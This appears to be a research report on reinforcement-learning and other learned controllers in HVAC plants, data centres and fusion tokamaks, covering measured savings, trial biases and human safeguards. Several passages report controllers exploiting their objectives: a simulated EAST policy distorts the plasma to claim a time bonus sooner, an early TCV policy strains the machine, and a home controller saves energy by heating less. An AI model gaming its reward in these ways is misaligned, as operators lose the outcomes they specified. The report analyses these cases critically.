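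A later trial gave a learned controller more direct authority, at a commercial data centre in China that hosts a large video-sharing website. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy entirely from operating records, without a simulator. The records were taken every five minutes and covered 20 months for one server room and 15 months for another. The policy set the fan speed and water valve of each air-cooling unit, which meant 22 commands for a room with 11 units. It had level 3 authority because it sent these commands directly to the equipment.

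To work with limited data, the researchers built some physics into the network. Its structure links each cooling unit to nearby temperature sensors. One part predicts how the room will change over the next step, another predicts the same change backwards in time, and training penalises any disagreement between them. On a small test rig, the network saved more energy with this constraint than without it.

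The reward was again a written formula:

r = r₀ − β₁Σf³ − β₂Σ ln(1 + e^(T − T_max)) − β₃Σv − β₄Σ ln(1 + e^(L − L_max))

Here *f* is a unit's fan speed, *v* is its valve opening, *L* is the temperature of the air leaving it, and *T* is the temperature at a sensor in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers. Fan speed is cubed because a fan's power varies with the cube of its speed, so running one 10 per cent slower cuts its power by 27 per cent. Each logarithm stays near zero when the temperature is well below its limit and grows by about one for each degree above it. Zhan and colleagues set the weights β so that all four terms had a similar average size in the old records. The balance between energy and overheating therefore came from the scale of past data, not from an estimate of the damage overheating would cause. On the test rig, making the overheating weight five or ten times larger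 changed the results little.

The operator expanded the trial in stages, letting the policies control four units in each room, then six, then all of them. The researchers checked each policy offline before using it and averaged each command with the previous four. They report more than 2,000 hours of operation in 2024 without breaching any safety or operating limit. If the hours were independent, a rate as high as one breach every four weeks of operation would still be compatible with that record at 95 per cent confidence.

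Their measure of efficiency is the electricity used by the cooling units as a percentage of the electricity used by the servers:

| Period in 2024 | Controller | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 May | Old PID loops | 4.32–4.42% | 6.03–6.04% |
| 7–9 May | Learned, some units | 3.62–3.68% | 5.16–5.19% |
| 23–29 September | Learned, some units | 3.63% | 5.06% |
| 30 October–12 November | Learned, all units | 3.40% (24 hours) | 4.85% (55 hours) |

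The published range is 14 to 21 per cent. The 21 per cent figure compares one to two days in autumn with a 14-hour baseline in May. Dividing by server load corrects for busier servers, but not for the season or other changes in the building over those six months. The May figures are a fairer comparison because they come from neighbouring days, and they give 14 to 18 per cent. Zhan and colleagues also ran four units in Room B under the learned policy for 14 days, then under PID control for the next 14. The learned policy was more efficient at every level of server load, which makes a chance result unlikely, although the trial switched controllers only once.

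The old loops were a fairly weak baseline. Each controlled its own unit independently, and several fans stayed at almost constant speed for long periods. Retuning the loops alone might have achieved part of the saving. The learned policy beat MPC on the test rig of 22 servers and one cooling unit, but each run lasted only six hours.

The percentages also cover only the cooling units in the server rooms, not the chillers that supply their cold water. Zhan and colleagues write that cooling typically uses 30 to 40 per cent of a data centre's electricity. If this site were typical, the fan savings would be less than 3 per cent of all its cooling energy. The policy slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly, which could have moved some of the work to the chillers. The water temperature and chilled-water pump speed stayed steady when the policy took over, so any shift was probably small,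 but meter readings from the chillers would be better evidence.

### The same demand, replayed in Darmstadt

The heating network at the Darmstadt research factory allowed a cleaner comparison than either cooling trial. Weather hardly affects it, and researchers could give both controllers the same heat demand, electricity demand and operating mode. The learned controller ran the plant stably, but Lademann and colleagues found that most of its advantage over the old rules disappeared outside the simulator:

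| | Simulation, rules | Simulation, learned | Plant, rules | Plant, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |
| Reward per day | −20 | −15 | −32 | −99 |

The last row matters most because it shows reward, which the controller was trained to maximise. It divides the published totals by the length of each test. The controller scored about a quarter better than the rules in simulation but about three times worse on the plant, mainly because the reward penalised the large shortfall in supply temperature. Only emissions stayed slightly better than under the rules.

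The storage tanks started the three-day plant tests at different temperatures. A controller that starts with a tank full of hot water can burn less gas for the first few hours, so the small difference in cost could easily be due to chance. The drop in supply temperature is harder to explain that way. *Supplementary Material* (Lademann, Clement and colleagues, 2026) contains these results and those of MPC and a market-based controller on the same network, so others can check how much the starting conditions mattered.

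### Saving energy by heating less

Any controller can save energy by providing less heating or cooling, so a fair comparison has to hold comfort constant. The month-long test in an Indiana house is one of the few to show how much difference this makes. Mulayim and colleagues modelled each day's electricity use as a straight line:

E = β(x − x₀)

With the outdoor temperature as *x*, the slope β was −5.25 kilowatt-hours per degree under the ordinary thermostat and −4.14 under the learned controller. The saving was 1 − 4.14/5.25, or 21 per cent. But the house was also cooler under the learned controller, averaging 18.3 °C compared with 19.9 °C under the thermostat. When the researchers used the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature as *x* instead, the slopes were −5.09 and −4.68, and the saving fell to 8 per cent.

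| | Saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature (95% interval) | Saving, adjusted for indoor temperature too (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.4) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |
| MPC | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) |

More than half of the learned controller's apparent saving came from a colder house. Neither column shows a statistically significant difference between the learned controller and MPC. They also ran in different winters, with the thermostat and MPC data from 2022–23 and the learned controller's from early 2025.

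Other recent trials had similar results, with one more favourable. Mulayim and colleagues cite a 30-day test from 2025 in a Swiss demonstration building, where a learned controller saved 26 to 32 per cent against a measured baseline without loss of comfort. They also cite a comparison in a commercial test building, where reinforcement learning saved 48 per cent and a form of predictive control saved slightly more. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a two-month trial by Silvestri and colleagues in a building cooled through its concrete structure. The learned controller regulated temperature 68 per cent better than the best rule-based controller and used no more energy. In simulation, it had used 29 per cent more energy than an ideal model predictive controller for the same comfort.

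### How a trial can overstate its saving

Many trials control a few rooms of a larger building and meter only those rooms, so they miss the heat that flows in from neighbouring rooms. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) calculate the resulting error in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*. A heated room might lose 45 watts through its outer walls for each degree it is warmer than the outdoors, and exchange 90 watts with its neighbours for each degree of difference between them. If a new controller keeps the room one degree cooler, its heater supplies 135 watts less, but the neighbours' heaters must supply 90 watts more. The building saves 45 watts, a third of what the room's meter shows. If the room had no outer walls, the building would save nothing. In Khabbazi and Kircher's simulation of a cold spell, the room's heating bill fell by 18 per cent and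 the whole building's by 1.5 per cent.

This error is common. Of 80 papers on field tests in commercial buildings, 46 reported tests that controlled only part of the building, and none of those explicitly corrected for heat from adjacent rooms. Khabbazi and colleagues found average energy savings of 27 per cent in tests of part of a building and 13 per cent in tests of whole buildings. The data-centre trial avoided the problem within each room because it counted the electricity of all the cooling units, including those still under PID control. The chiller trials metered only the chiller plants. If a plant saves energy by supplying warmer water, fans elsewhere in the building may have to run faster to deliver the same cooling.

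Short tests can also overstate savings, because walls and floors store heat. A controller that lets a building cool down uses some of that heat, and when the old controller returns, it has to use extra energy to warm the walls and floors again. This effect can account for much of the saving in a three-day test but hardly matters over a month. In homes, reported cost savings averaged 57 per cent in tests shorter than a week and 22 per cent in longer tests.

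Publication bias would produce the same pattern. Suppose every controller truly saves 10 per cent, trials measure this with a random error of 7 percentage points, and researchers publish only results above 10 per cent. The published average would be about 15.6 per cent. If shorter trials doubled the error, the average would be about 21 per cent. Nobody knows how strong this selection is in practice, but Khabbazi and colleagues point to the pressure to publish impressive results, and only 9 per cent of the papers they reviewed give a confidence interval. Companies also have reasons to be selective. Employees of Google, DeepMind and Trane wrote up the chiller trials, and a company that helped to fund the data-centre trial employed several of its authors. The Darmstadt result is valuable partly because the researchers published it even though it was disappointing.

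Khabbazi and colleagues tried to remove the worst of these errors by keeping only tests that had a measured baseline, covered all or most of a building and lasted at least a week. This left 53 of the original 206 tests. Their average energy savings were 15 per cent in commercial buildings and 22 per cent in homes, with cost savings of 13 and 16 per cent. *From theory to practice*, a review of practical MPC projects, reports average electricity savings of 25 per cent, though most of the 53 tests probably used MPC too. The filters can't remove publication bias, and in many cases they can't remove savings that came from reduced comfort.

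### The saving to expect

In a large cooling plant that still runs on ordinary rules, learned control can reasonably be expected to save 5 to 15 per cent of the energy used by the equipment it controls. Savings at the two chiller plants fell within that range, as did those at the Indiana house after correction for indoor temperature. Savings on the data-centre fans were slightly higher, but the comparison was with weak control loops and covered only a small part of the cooling system. The Darmstadt trial shows that a policy that transfers badly from its simulator can save nothing or even increase energy use. Savings are likely to be smaller at a site whose engineers have recently tuned its rules. They could be larger at a site with neglected controls, though tuning those controls would be a cheaper first step.

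The best estimate is that learned controllers save about zero additional energy in plants already run by a good MPC. The direct comparisons are few and short, so the true difference could be several percentage points in either direction. If that estimate is right, learned controllers will replace MPC mainly because they are cheaper to install and maintain, and their energy savings will matter most at the many sites that never adopted MPC.

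## Experiments on fusion machines

Researchers have let learned controllers directly command the magnets and heating of fusion machines, even though a fusion plasma can escape control within milliseconds. They have done so only for seconds at a time. Cooling and heating plants, by contrast, change over minutes, which usually leaves time for a person or a conventional controller to step in.

### Why nobody can approve each command

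A tokamak holds a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles, inside a ring-shaped chamber. Coils around the ring and an electric current in the plasma create the magnetic field that confines it. A second set of coils controls the plasma's shape and position, microwaves and beams of fast atoms heat it, and valves feed in gas. Each run is called a shot, and most shots on the machines discussed here last a few seconds or less.

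Designers stretch the plasma vertically because a tall plasma holds its heat better. But a tall plasma is also unstable, and if it moves slightly up or down, the displacement grows exponentially unless the coils push it back. Suppose a displacement of 1 millimetre grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every 5 milliseconds. It reaches 10 centimetres after

5 × ln(100) ≈ 23 milliseconds

In gHale's *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (2026), Andy Rothstein of Princeton University explains that even a very focused operator needs seconds to respond. Level 1 authority, in which a human approves each action, is therefore impossible during a shot. Conventional control loops also act without this approval, so a learned controller doesn't remove any existing human approval. People set the targets and limits before the shot and study the data afterwards.

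Tokamak operators are also used to losing shots to disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly collapses and can put severe loads on the machine. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, report that 38 per cent of 251 recent shots on that machine, run by the Chinese company ENN, ended in disruption. Loss of vertical control caused 77 per cent of those disruptions. At JET, a much larger European tokamak, the disruption rate fell from about 15 per cent to below 4 per cent over a decade. Because shots are so often lost under conventional control, losing one more to test a new controller matters little, provided that the machine survives.

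### Magnets in Lausanne, tearing in San Diego

In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used reinforcement learning to control the magnets of TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) describes how the policy stabilised complex plasma shapes. The policy worked directly from raw magnetic readings, whereas a conventional system first uses them to reconstruct the plasma's outline.

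*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI solutions, reports that an early version of the policy strained the machine. The team took the auxiliary coils out of the policy's control and retrained it. Removing an actuator is crude, but it is often more reliable than trying to describe mechanical strain in a reward.

Two years later, researchers used RL to avoid tearing instabilities on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego and the largest magnetic fusion facility in the United States. In a tearing instability, the magnetic field lines break and reconnect, which can end the shot. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* describes how the researchers first trained a network to estimate the likelihood of tearing, then trained the policy using that network as its environment. On the real machine, the policy adjusted the plasma's shape and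 the power of the heating beams to keep the estimated likelihood below a threshold. Princeton Engineering (2024) reports that the model could forecast tearing up to 300 milliseconds ahead. *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers*, by Rothstein, Seo and colleagues, describes an RL controller of this kind as the first on DIII-D to run in the standard operating mode planned for ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France.

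The objective in this experiment was partly learned. People chose the threshold, but a trained network estimated the likelihood of a tear, which the policy had to keep below that threshold. If the network underestimated the danger in an unfamiliar plasma, the policy could keep the estimate below the threshold while the field tore. Researchers can check for this afterwards because a tear shows up in the magnetic measurements.

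### Direct control of shape and position

DIII-D's usual shape controller reconstructs the plasma's boundary by fitting the equations of magnetic equilibrium to sensor readings. PID loops then convert errors in the boundary into commands for 18 coils. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) replaced both steps with one small neural network. Every 250 microseconds, the network converted magnetic readings into commands for the power supplies of all 18 coils, which gave it level 3 authority.

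The policy needed about 500,000 practice steps of one millisecond each, or just over eight minutes of plasma time. The Darmstadt heating network would take nearly three years to provide that many steps. Time is therefore not the main obstacle to learning on a tokamak, but the researchers used a simulator to avoid losing many shots.

The researchers tested the policy at the end of shots that other scientists had finished using. The first test lasted half a second. The second lasted three seconds, three times as long as the longest training episode. During the second test, the operators switched off the separate fast loop that stabilises the plasma vertically, and control got no worse. However, the plasma's outer edge had moved much closer to the wall, partly because the heating was stronger than in the policy's reference case.

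In the simulator, the plasma had always cooled during an episode. For the second round of tests, the researchers trained new policies on plasmas whose pressure stayed constant. These policies kept the boundary within about 1.5 centimetres of its target and the centre within 1 centimetre, even when the heating changed. They were less accurate, with vertical errors of around 4 centimetres, near the X-point, where magnetic field lines cross at the edge of the plasma. Each policy also works with only one arrangement of the coil wiring, and staff can change the wiring between shots.

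On EXL-50U, Xing and colleagues gave a policy a narrower job, which was to set the voltage that keeps the plasma from moving up or down. Its reward at each step was

r = |Z before the step| − |Z after the step|

where Z is the plasma's height above or below the middle of the chamber. The policy took over for 100 to 200 milliseconds in more than ten shots and kept the plasma stable while the plasma current was steady. In seven of these shots, the researchers compared it with the PID controller that had run just before. Both kept the average error to between about 1 and 5 millimetres, but the policy used less voltage in all seven.

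If the two controllers tended to use the same voltage, the policy would use less in all seven comparisons less than 1 per cent of the time. But the PID controller always went first, so the plasma may have been easier to hold by the time the policy took over. The reward didn't include voltage, so the lower use was a by-product of training, and a different policy with the same score might have used more. In one shot, control became visibly worse when the plasma current began to fall, because the policy had learned on a model that no longer matched the plasma.

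| | Machine, year of publication | What the policy controlled | Longest control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real shots | TCV, 2022 | Magnetic coils | — | Stabilised complex shapes |
| Real shots | DIII-D, 2024 | Plasma shape and beam power | — | Kept estimated tearing likelihood under a threshold |
| Real shots | DIII-D, 2025 | 18 shaping coils | 3 s | Boundary within about 1.5 cm in later tests |
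| Real shots | EXL-50U, 2026 | Voltage of the vertical-control coils | 0.2 s | Error of about 1–5 mm, similar to PID |
| Simulation | EAST, 2026 | 12 coils and the gas supply | 1.2 s | Completed 58% of 1,024 scenarios |

Researchers have also applied RL to other machines. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists magnetic control on the Chinese tokamaks EAST and HL-3, and control of broader plasma properties on KSTAR in South Korea. The list gives no figures and doesn't separate real shots from simulated ones, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments in the table. The HL-3 project used a simulator learned from data. The 2021 KSTAR work used feedforward control, meaning the policy planned the settings in advance instead of reacting to the plasma.

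Learned components can also play a smaller role. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) reports an experiment on the British machine MAST Upgrade in which neural networks emulate part of the shape-control calculation.

### PACMAN: many models on one machine

Most learned controllers for tokamaks have been one-off projects, each with its own software. PACMAN, short for "Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning", is a common framework that researchers at Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory built for DIII-D. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes its four blocks:

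1. The input block collects the latest measurements and checks them for faults, such as an out-of-date reading or an impossible temperature.
2. The model block runs the trained models, which estimate what the plasma is doing or is about to do.
3. The controller block turns those estimates into commands.
4. The output block checks the commands for conflicts, restricts each one to a fixed range and passes it to the lower-level software that runs the equipment.

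The full sequence typically takes about 20 milliseconds and repeats throughout the shot. That is too slow to stop a sudden vertical displacement, so separate, faster loops still handle vertical stability.

The researchers describe five experiments on the real machine:

| Purpose | What training produced | What chose the commands | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a pressure target and create layers that slow the loss of heat | A complete RL policy | The policy | Heating beams and microwaves |
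| Avoid tearing | A forecast of tearing | Fixed thresholds | Microwave mirrors |
| Predict bursts of energy from the plasma's edge | A forecast of bursts | An existing controller outside PACMAN | None directly |
| Suppress waves driven by fast particles | A wave detector | A proportional rule | Heating beams |
| Match target profiles of density and rotation | A model of the plasma | MPC | Beams, microwaves and gas |

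Only the first of these is a learned controller in the strict sense. Two of four further experiments that used PACMAN also had RL controllers, for a total of three out of nine. Although the machine's staff are enthusiastic about machine learning, most projects used it for prediction and left the decision to logic an engineer could read.

The RL controller had complete control of the heating, within hard-coded limits, and worked on a 50-millisecond cycle. One network assessed the insulating layers in the plasma and selected one of three other networks to set the power of the beams and microwaves. The researchers had trained the controller in a simulator, using a design first developed for DEMO, a planned demonstration power plant.

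The tearing controller predicted the instability about 200 milliseconds ahead, or ten cycles of 20 milliseconds. Conventional controllers can react only after a tear has begun. When the predicted probability passed 10 per cent, PACMAN aimed the first of DIII-D's microwave sources at the region where the tear would form. At 20 per cent it redirected a second source, and so on. Engineers can make this response less sensitive by raising a threshold, but changing the RL controller's behaviour would probably require retraining it.

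A PACMAN controller issues no command if its essential inputs are faulty. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same equipment, the output block sends neither and alerts the operators. But *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* acknowledges that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action. A plasma may need a correction at once, whereas a chiller can usually run on its last settings for a few minutes. The paper suggests that later versions could instead shut the plasma down in a controlled way.

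PACMAN's most important result for the pace of adoption may be that it reduces installation work. Building the framework and installing the first model took months, while installing the second took a couple of days, Rothstein told gHale. In Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026), Egemen Kolemen of Princeton says that PACMAN's modularity turns one-off demonstrations into infrastructure for the whole field. So far, the saving applies only to one machine and the team that built the software. The researchers expect PACMAN to adapt easily to other tokamaks, which installing it on a second machine would test.

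### A simulated ramp-up, and what its reward encouraged

The controllers described so far mostly took over a plasma that already had roughly the right form. In October 2026, Adishchev and colleagues at the company Next Step Fusion tried the harder task of starting from a small round plasma touching the inner wall, in a simulation of EAST. Their policy had to raise the current and density, enlarge the plasma and detach it from the wall. The goal was a diverted plasma, in which the magnetic field steers the exhaust to a part of the chamber called the divertor. The policy adjusted the coils and gas supply every millisecond for 1.2 seconds, while a conventional control loop kept the plasma vertically stable.

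The researchers tested one trained policy on 1,024 scenarios with different targets. It formed a diverted plasma in 86 per cent of them, held it for at least half a second in 67 per cent and kept it to the end in 58 per cent. Most failures came at high current:

| Target current | Scenarios | Diverted plasma formed | Held to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200–250 kA | 341 | 100% | 73% |
| 250–300 kA | 341 | 98% | 74% |
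| 300–350 kA | 342 | 59% | 28% |

Adishchev and colleagues believe no controller could reach some of the high-current targets without extra heating. That doesn't explain why about a quarter of the easier scenarios also ended early. The researchers consider the policy accurate enough for planning shots but not for running them, and say a conventional controller can achieve better control.

The reward shows how a sensible incentive can change behaviour in other ways. It first converts each error *d*, such as the distance between the actual and requested boundary, into a score:

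score = 1 ÷ (1 + (d/m)²)

Here *m* is the error that earns a score of one half. A formula that approximates the minimum then combines the scores, so the worst score counts most and an excellent current score can't make up for a bad shape score. The reward also adds one point for every millisecond in the diverted phase. Without that bonus, a policy could score well by holding the initial plasma against the wall and never attempting the difficult transition to the diverted phase.

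The bonus is large compared with the penalty for a wrong shape. For the boundary, *m* is 60 centimetres, and the simulation stops if any point is more than 20 centimetres from its target. Even at 20 centimetres, the shape score is

1 ÷ (1 + (20/60)²) = 0.9

If no other score falls, a badly distorted plasma loses at most 0.1 points per millisecond. Fifty milliseconds of distortion would subtract at most 5 points, while reaching the diverted phase ten milliseconds sooner would add about 10.

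The trained policy stretched the plasma much faster than its targets specified. In three test runs that the researchers describe in detail, the plasma was already 1.8 times as tall as it was wide when the divertor formed, after about 0.2 seconds. On a steady ramp from a round plasma to the final target, the ratio would have been about 1.3 at that point. The transition came at about 100 kiloamperes in all three runs, whatever the final target. Above that current, the diverted phase starts to count toward the reward, so the policy seems to have made the transition about as early as the bonus allowed.

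Adishchev and colleagues had expected the bonus to permit short deviations, and they argue that the stretched shape may make the transition smoother and more stable. Both explanations could be true, and retraining the policy with a smaller bonus or a higher current threshold would help to separate them. The same behaviour appeared in almost every version of the policy, so it was not an accident of one training run. The written reward is enough to explain it without a hidden goal.

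### SPARC and the DeepMind partnership

The best-known plan to use RL on a new fusion machine is for SPARC, the tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building in Massachusetts. SPARC is meant to produce more energy from fusion than it takes to sustain the plasma. On 28 August 2026, Shankland wrote in CFS's *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* that the company would start operating SPARC "in coming months". By then, CFS had tested 13 of the machine's main magnets. It plans to begin with a simple first plasma, then raise the power gradually.

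Google DeepMind announced its partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) in October 2025. The most developed part is TORAX, an open-source plasma simulator that CFS was already using daily. The companies also use reinforcement learning and other search methods to look for good operating plans in simulation. CFS's *With AI alliance, Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next level* compares this search to plotting a flight's route before take-off.

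Using RL to control SPARC's plasma is at an earlier stage. At full power, SPARC's exhaust will concentrate intense heat on a small area of the wall, and Google DeepMind was investigating whether RL could move the plasma to spread that heat. It also proposed using RL to tune conventional controllers for a particular shot, which would leave the final commands to ordinary control software. Commonwealth Fusion Systems describes a more ambitious possibility, in which a trained system receives a high-level goal, such as maximum fusion power within the machine's limits, and guides the control system towards it.

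These research plans don't commit the companies to putting a learned controller in charge. Google has also invested in CFS and agreed to buy power from its first commercial plant, so neither company is a neutral judge of the prospects. Conventional controllers will probably run SPARC's first plasmas, with learned ones tried later for specific tasks such as spreading the heat.

### How far the results carry over

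Research tokamaks will probably continue to give learned controllers level 3 authority. Their staff already have to trust automatic control during a shot, fixed limits restrict what a bad command can do, and researchers can examine every failure before the next attempt. PACMAN makes it easier to try another controller. DIII-D is therefore a strong candidate for the first routine use of learned control on a fusion machine. But experiments so far have tested learned controllers in selected shots or parts of shots, and none has put one in charge for most of a machine's operating hours.

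The experiments also provide little evidence of reliability. If a controller succeeds in all of ten independent shots, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The longest interval in the table of real shots is three seconds, and a year of continuous operation is about ten million times as long. Such short tests can't show how well a controller works as the equipment ages.

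Such a controller would be harder to use in a fusion power plant. Subbotin and colleagues point out that the shielding around a power plant's plasma will leave room for fewer sensors and actuators, and that its pulses will be long. Researchers have begun to work on the shortage of sensors, for example in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026). Subbotin and colleagues also suggest defining a narrow range of normal operation and activating machine protection whenever the plasma leaves it. That could limit the harm from an unfamiliar situation, but frequent shutdowns would reduce the amount of electricity the plant could sell. None of these experiments tested whether a regulator would license a power plant that depended on a learned controller.

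The need for speed is a good reason to automate control, and sometimes to replace a slow physics calculation with a learned model, but it is not a reason to use a learned objective. A controller may have to act every 250 microseconds, but people can take hours or days between experiments to decide what it should aim for. They did so in these experiments, even when a trained network measured part of the result. Fusion research could therefore give learned controllers a great deal of authority while people continue to choose the goals.

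## Learned control in daily service: data centres and chemical plants

A few companies have run learned control systems for years, through summers, winters and maintenance shutdowns, whereas fusion researchers have tested them for seconds at a time. The best-known example is the cooling of Google's data centres, and the best-documented is a distillation column in Japan. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies that operate or sell these systems. It suggests that learned control can last in daily service, at least in narrow tasks where engineers wrote the objective.

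### Google's path from forecasts to direct control

Google first used machine learning to predict how efficiently a data centre would run. The usual measure is power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = energy used by the whole building ÷ energy used by its computing equipment

At a PUE of 1.1, cooling, electrical losses and everything else add 10 per cent to the energy the computers use. Jim Gao, an engineer on Google's data-centre team, trained a neural network on operating records to predict PUE. *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization* (Gao, 2014) reports an average error of 0.004, and *Better data centers through machine learning* (Kava, 2014) describes the models as 99.6 per cent accurate. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because PUE cannot fall below 1 and an efficient site stays close to it. An error of 0.004 is 4 per cent of an overhead of 0.1. Staff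 still used the models to find a temporary cooling arrangement that reduced the loss of efficiency when they had to take some servers offline for a few days.

By 2016 the software was recommending settings, which is level 1 authority. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe one group of networks that predicted future PUE. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended settings would not break an operating limit. In a live test, cooling energy fell by 40 per cent and total overhead by 15 per cent. At a PUE of 1.1, that 15 per cent cut would lower the ratio to 1.085 and save about 1.4 per cent of the building's electricity. Evans and Gao show measurements from only one typical day of testing. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that the 40 per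 cent figure was later criticised for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

Saving labour was one reason to move from recommendations to automatic control. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Gao recalls that plant operators grew tired of checking their email every 15 minutes for the next recommendation and entering it by hand. A site that starts at level 1 therefore has a reason to move to level 2, even if closing the loop saves no extra energy.

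About a year later, Google gave the software direct control of cooling. Gamble and Gao (2018) reported in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that it was running the cooling in "multiple" Google data centres. Every five minutes, the software collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the energy use for different combinations of settings, and chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that met a set of safety constraints.

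Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The cloud software estimated its confidence in each action and discarded those with low confidence. It checked the chosen action against the operators' limits, and the local control system checked it again on arrival. The software monitored the safety constraints continuously and stayed in constant contact with the plant. If it broke a constraint, it switched automatically to a neutral state, making the transfer gradually to avoid sudden changes. The old rules remained available as a backup, and operators could override the AI at any time.

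The reported saving in electricity per unit of cooling rose from 12 per cent at launch to around 30 per cent nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more training data. But they compared the system with the plant's own past performance, so repairs, weather or changes in server load could explain part of the gain. The 30 per cent saving is well above the 9 and 13 per cent that the later alternate-day trials found at two chiller plants. It is below the 40 per cent from the recommendation stage, perhaps because Google restricted the automatic system to a narrower range of settings.

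It is unclear how far Google has extended the system since 2018. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes a deployment across the company's global fleet, beginning in 2016. That date does not fit Google's account, since the 2016 software only made recommendations, and Gao told Sequoia Capital that the pilot involved "a couple of data centers". The most reliable description of the system's extent is therefore still the one from August 2018, which says "multiple" data centres. The whole fleet may now run under learned control, but a forecast should not assume that it does.

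### Whether Google's system is reinforcement learning

Gao calls the Google system RL, as does Data Centre Magazine. The 2018 announcement never uses the term. What it describes looks more like an ordinary optimiser searching a learned model:

choose the permitted action *a* with the lowest Ê(s, a)

Here Ê(s, a) is the energy use that the networks predict if the controller takes action *a* when the plant is in state *s*. A controller trained by RL might instead choose the action with the highest Q(s, a), the expected long-run return.

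The two rules give the same action when the reward is the negative of the energy used in the next period and the discount factor γ is zero. Q(s, a) then equals −E(s, a), so the action with the highest Q has the lowest energy use. Google's method could therefore count as RL with a very short horizon if the system also learns from the results of its own actions.

A short horizon does little harm when today's settings hardly affect tomorrow's conditions. Rawat describes a check for this in Horizon, a platform that Facebook built for running RL in its products. Horizon tests whether any measured condition both responds to the controller's actions and helps to predict the reward. If none does, estimating the immediate return of each action is enough. A cooling plant without storage may come close to this. But filling a large tank of cold water uses energy now to save it hours later, so an optimiser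 that looks only one hour ahead would never fill it.

Gao justifies the RL label by the system's learning, not its planning horizon. The system acts, compares the result with its prediction and improves, whereas fixed rules don't adapt as pipes corrode and equipment ages. But Gao also describes the mathematical problem as constrained optimisation, and says that RL and control engineering arrived at similar ideas under different names. Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) used both labels for another Google project, titling their paper *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* and describing the work as "an application of RL" in the abstract. Their system learned to regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor after a few hours of exploration.

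On either reading, Google's engineers wrote the objective, which was to use less energy without breaking the constraints. The design still affects how operators can change that objective. If they lower a temperature limit, an optimiser applies the new limit in its next search, whereas a trained policy usually needs retraining or an outside check that blocks some of its commands. By the definitions at the start of this report, Google's system is a learned model inside an optimiser, so it does not count as a learned controller, however many sites it runs.

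### Airflow at Meta

Meta's system, by contrast, is a learned controller. Most of Meta's data centres use outdoor air for cooling. The air passes through filters and a misting chamber, and a wall of fans pushes it into the server hall. Separate control loops handle the temperature, humidity and flow of the supply air. Its temperature must stay between 18 and 30 °C and its relative humidity between 13 and 80 per cent.

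As Meta describes the project, a simple formula previously calculated the airflow target from a few readings, such as server load and the pressure difference between the cold and hot aisles. The trained policy now has level 2 authority over that one number. It sets the target, and the building's ordinary control system runs the fans to meet it.

The engineers trained the policy in a physics-based simulator. Each practice run started from conditions that sensors had recorded at a real site. The software tried different airflow targets, used the simulator to predict the result of each, and kept the ones that earned the best reward. Training then adjusted the policy to choose those targets in the same conditions. The engineers also simulated weather and loads that had never occurred at the site. This approach can produce a controller for a new building that has no operating records, which would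 help the method spread.

The pilot began in one data-centre region in 2021. Over the next couple of years, the policy cut the supply fans' energy use by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent on average, and temperatures stayed within their limits. Fan power varies with the cube of airflow, so moving about 7 per cent less air would save 20 per cent of the energy. Water use may have fallen less because the policy reduced airflow less in hot or dry weather, when the site evaporates water to condition the air.

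These are company figures from one region, given without an error range. They are plausible, since the old formula was simple and the fans were probably supplying more air than the servers needed. In 2024 Meta was extending the method to its other existing data centres and planned to use it in designing new ones for AI. It did not say how many sites were involved.

### Companies that sell closed-loop cooling

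Google and Meta had the engineers and data to build their own systems, but other operators would have to buy them. Gao left DeepMind and co-founded Phaidra to sell such a product, and told Sequoia Capital that there were still very few uses of RL in production outside the largest technology companies. Gao attributes this to missing data. Some industrial customers had sensors throughout the plant but deleted the readings after 90 days because they only used them to investigate faults.

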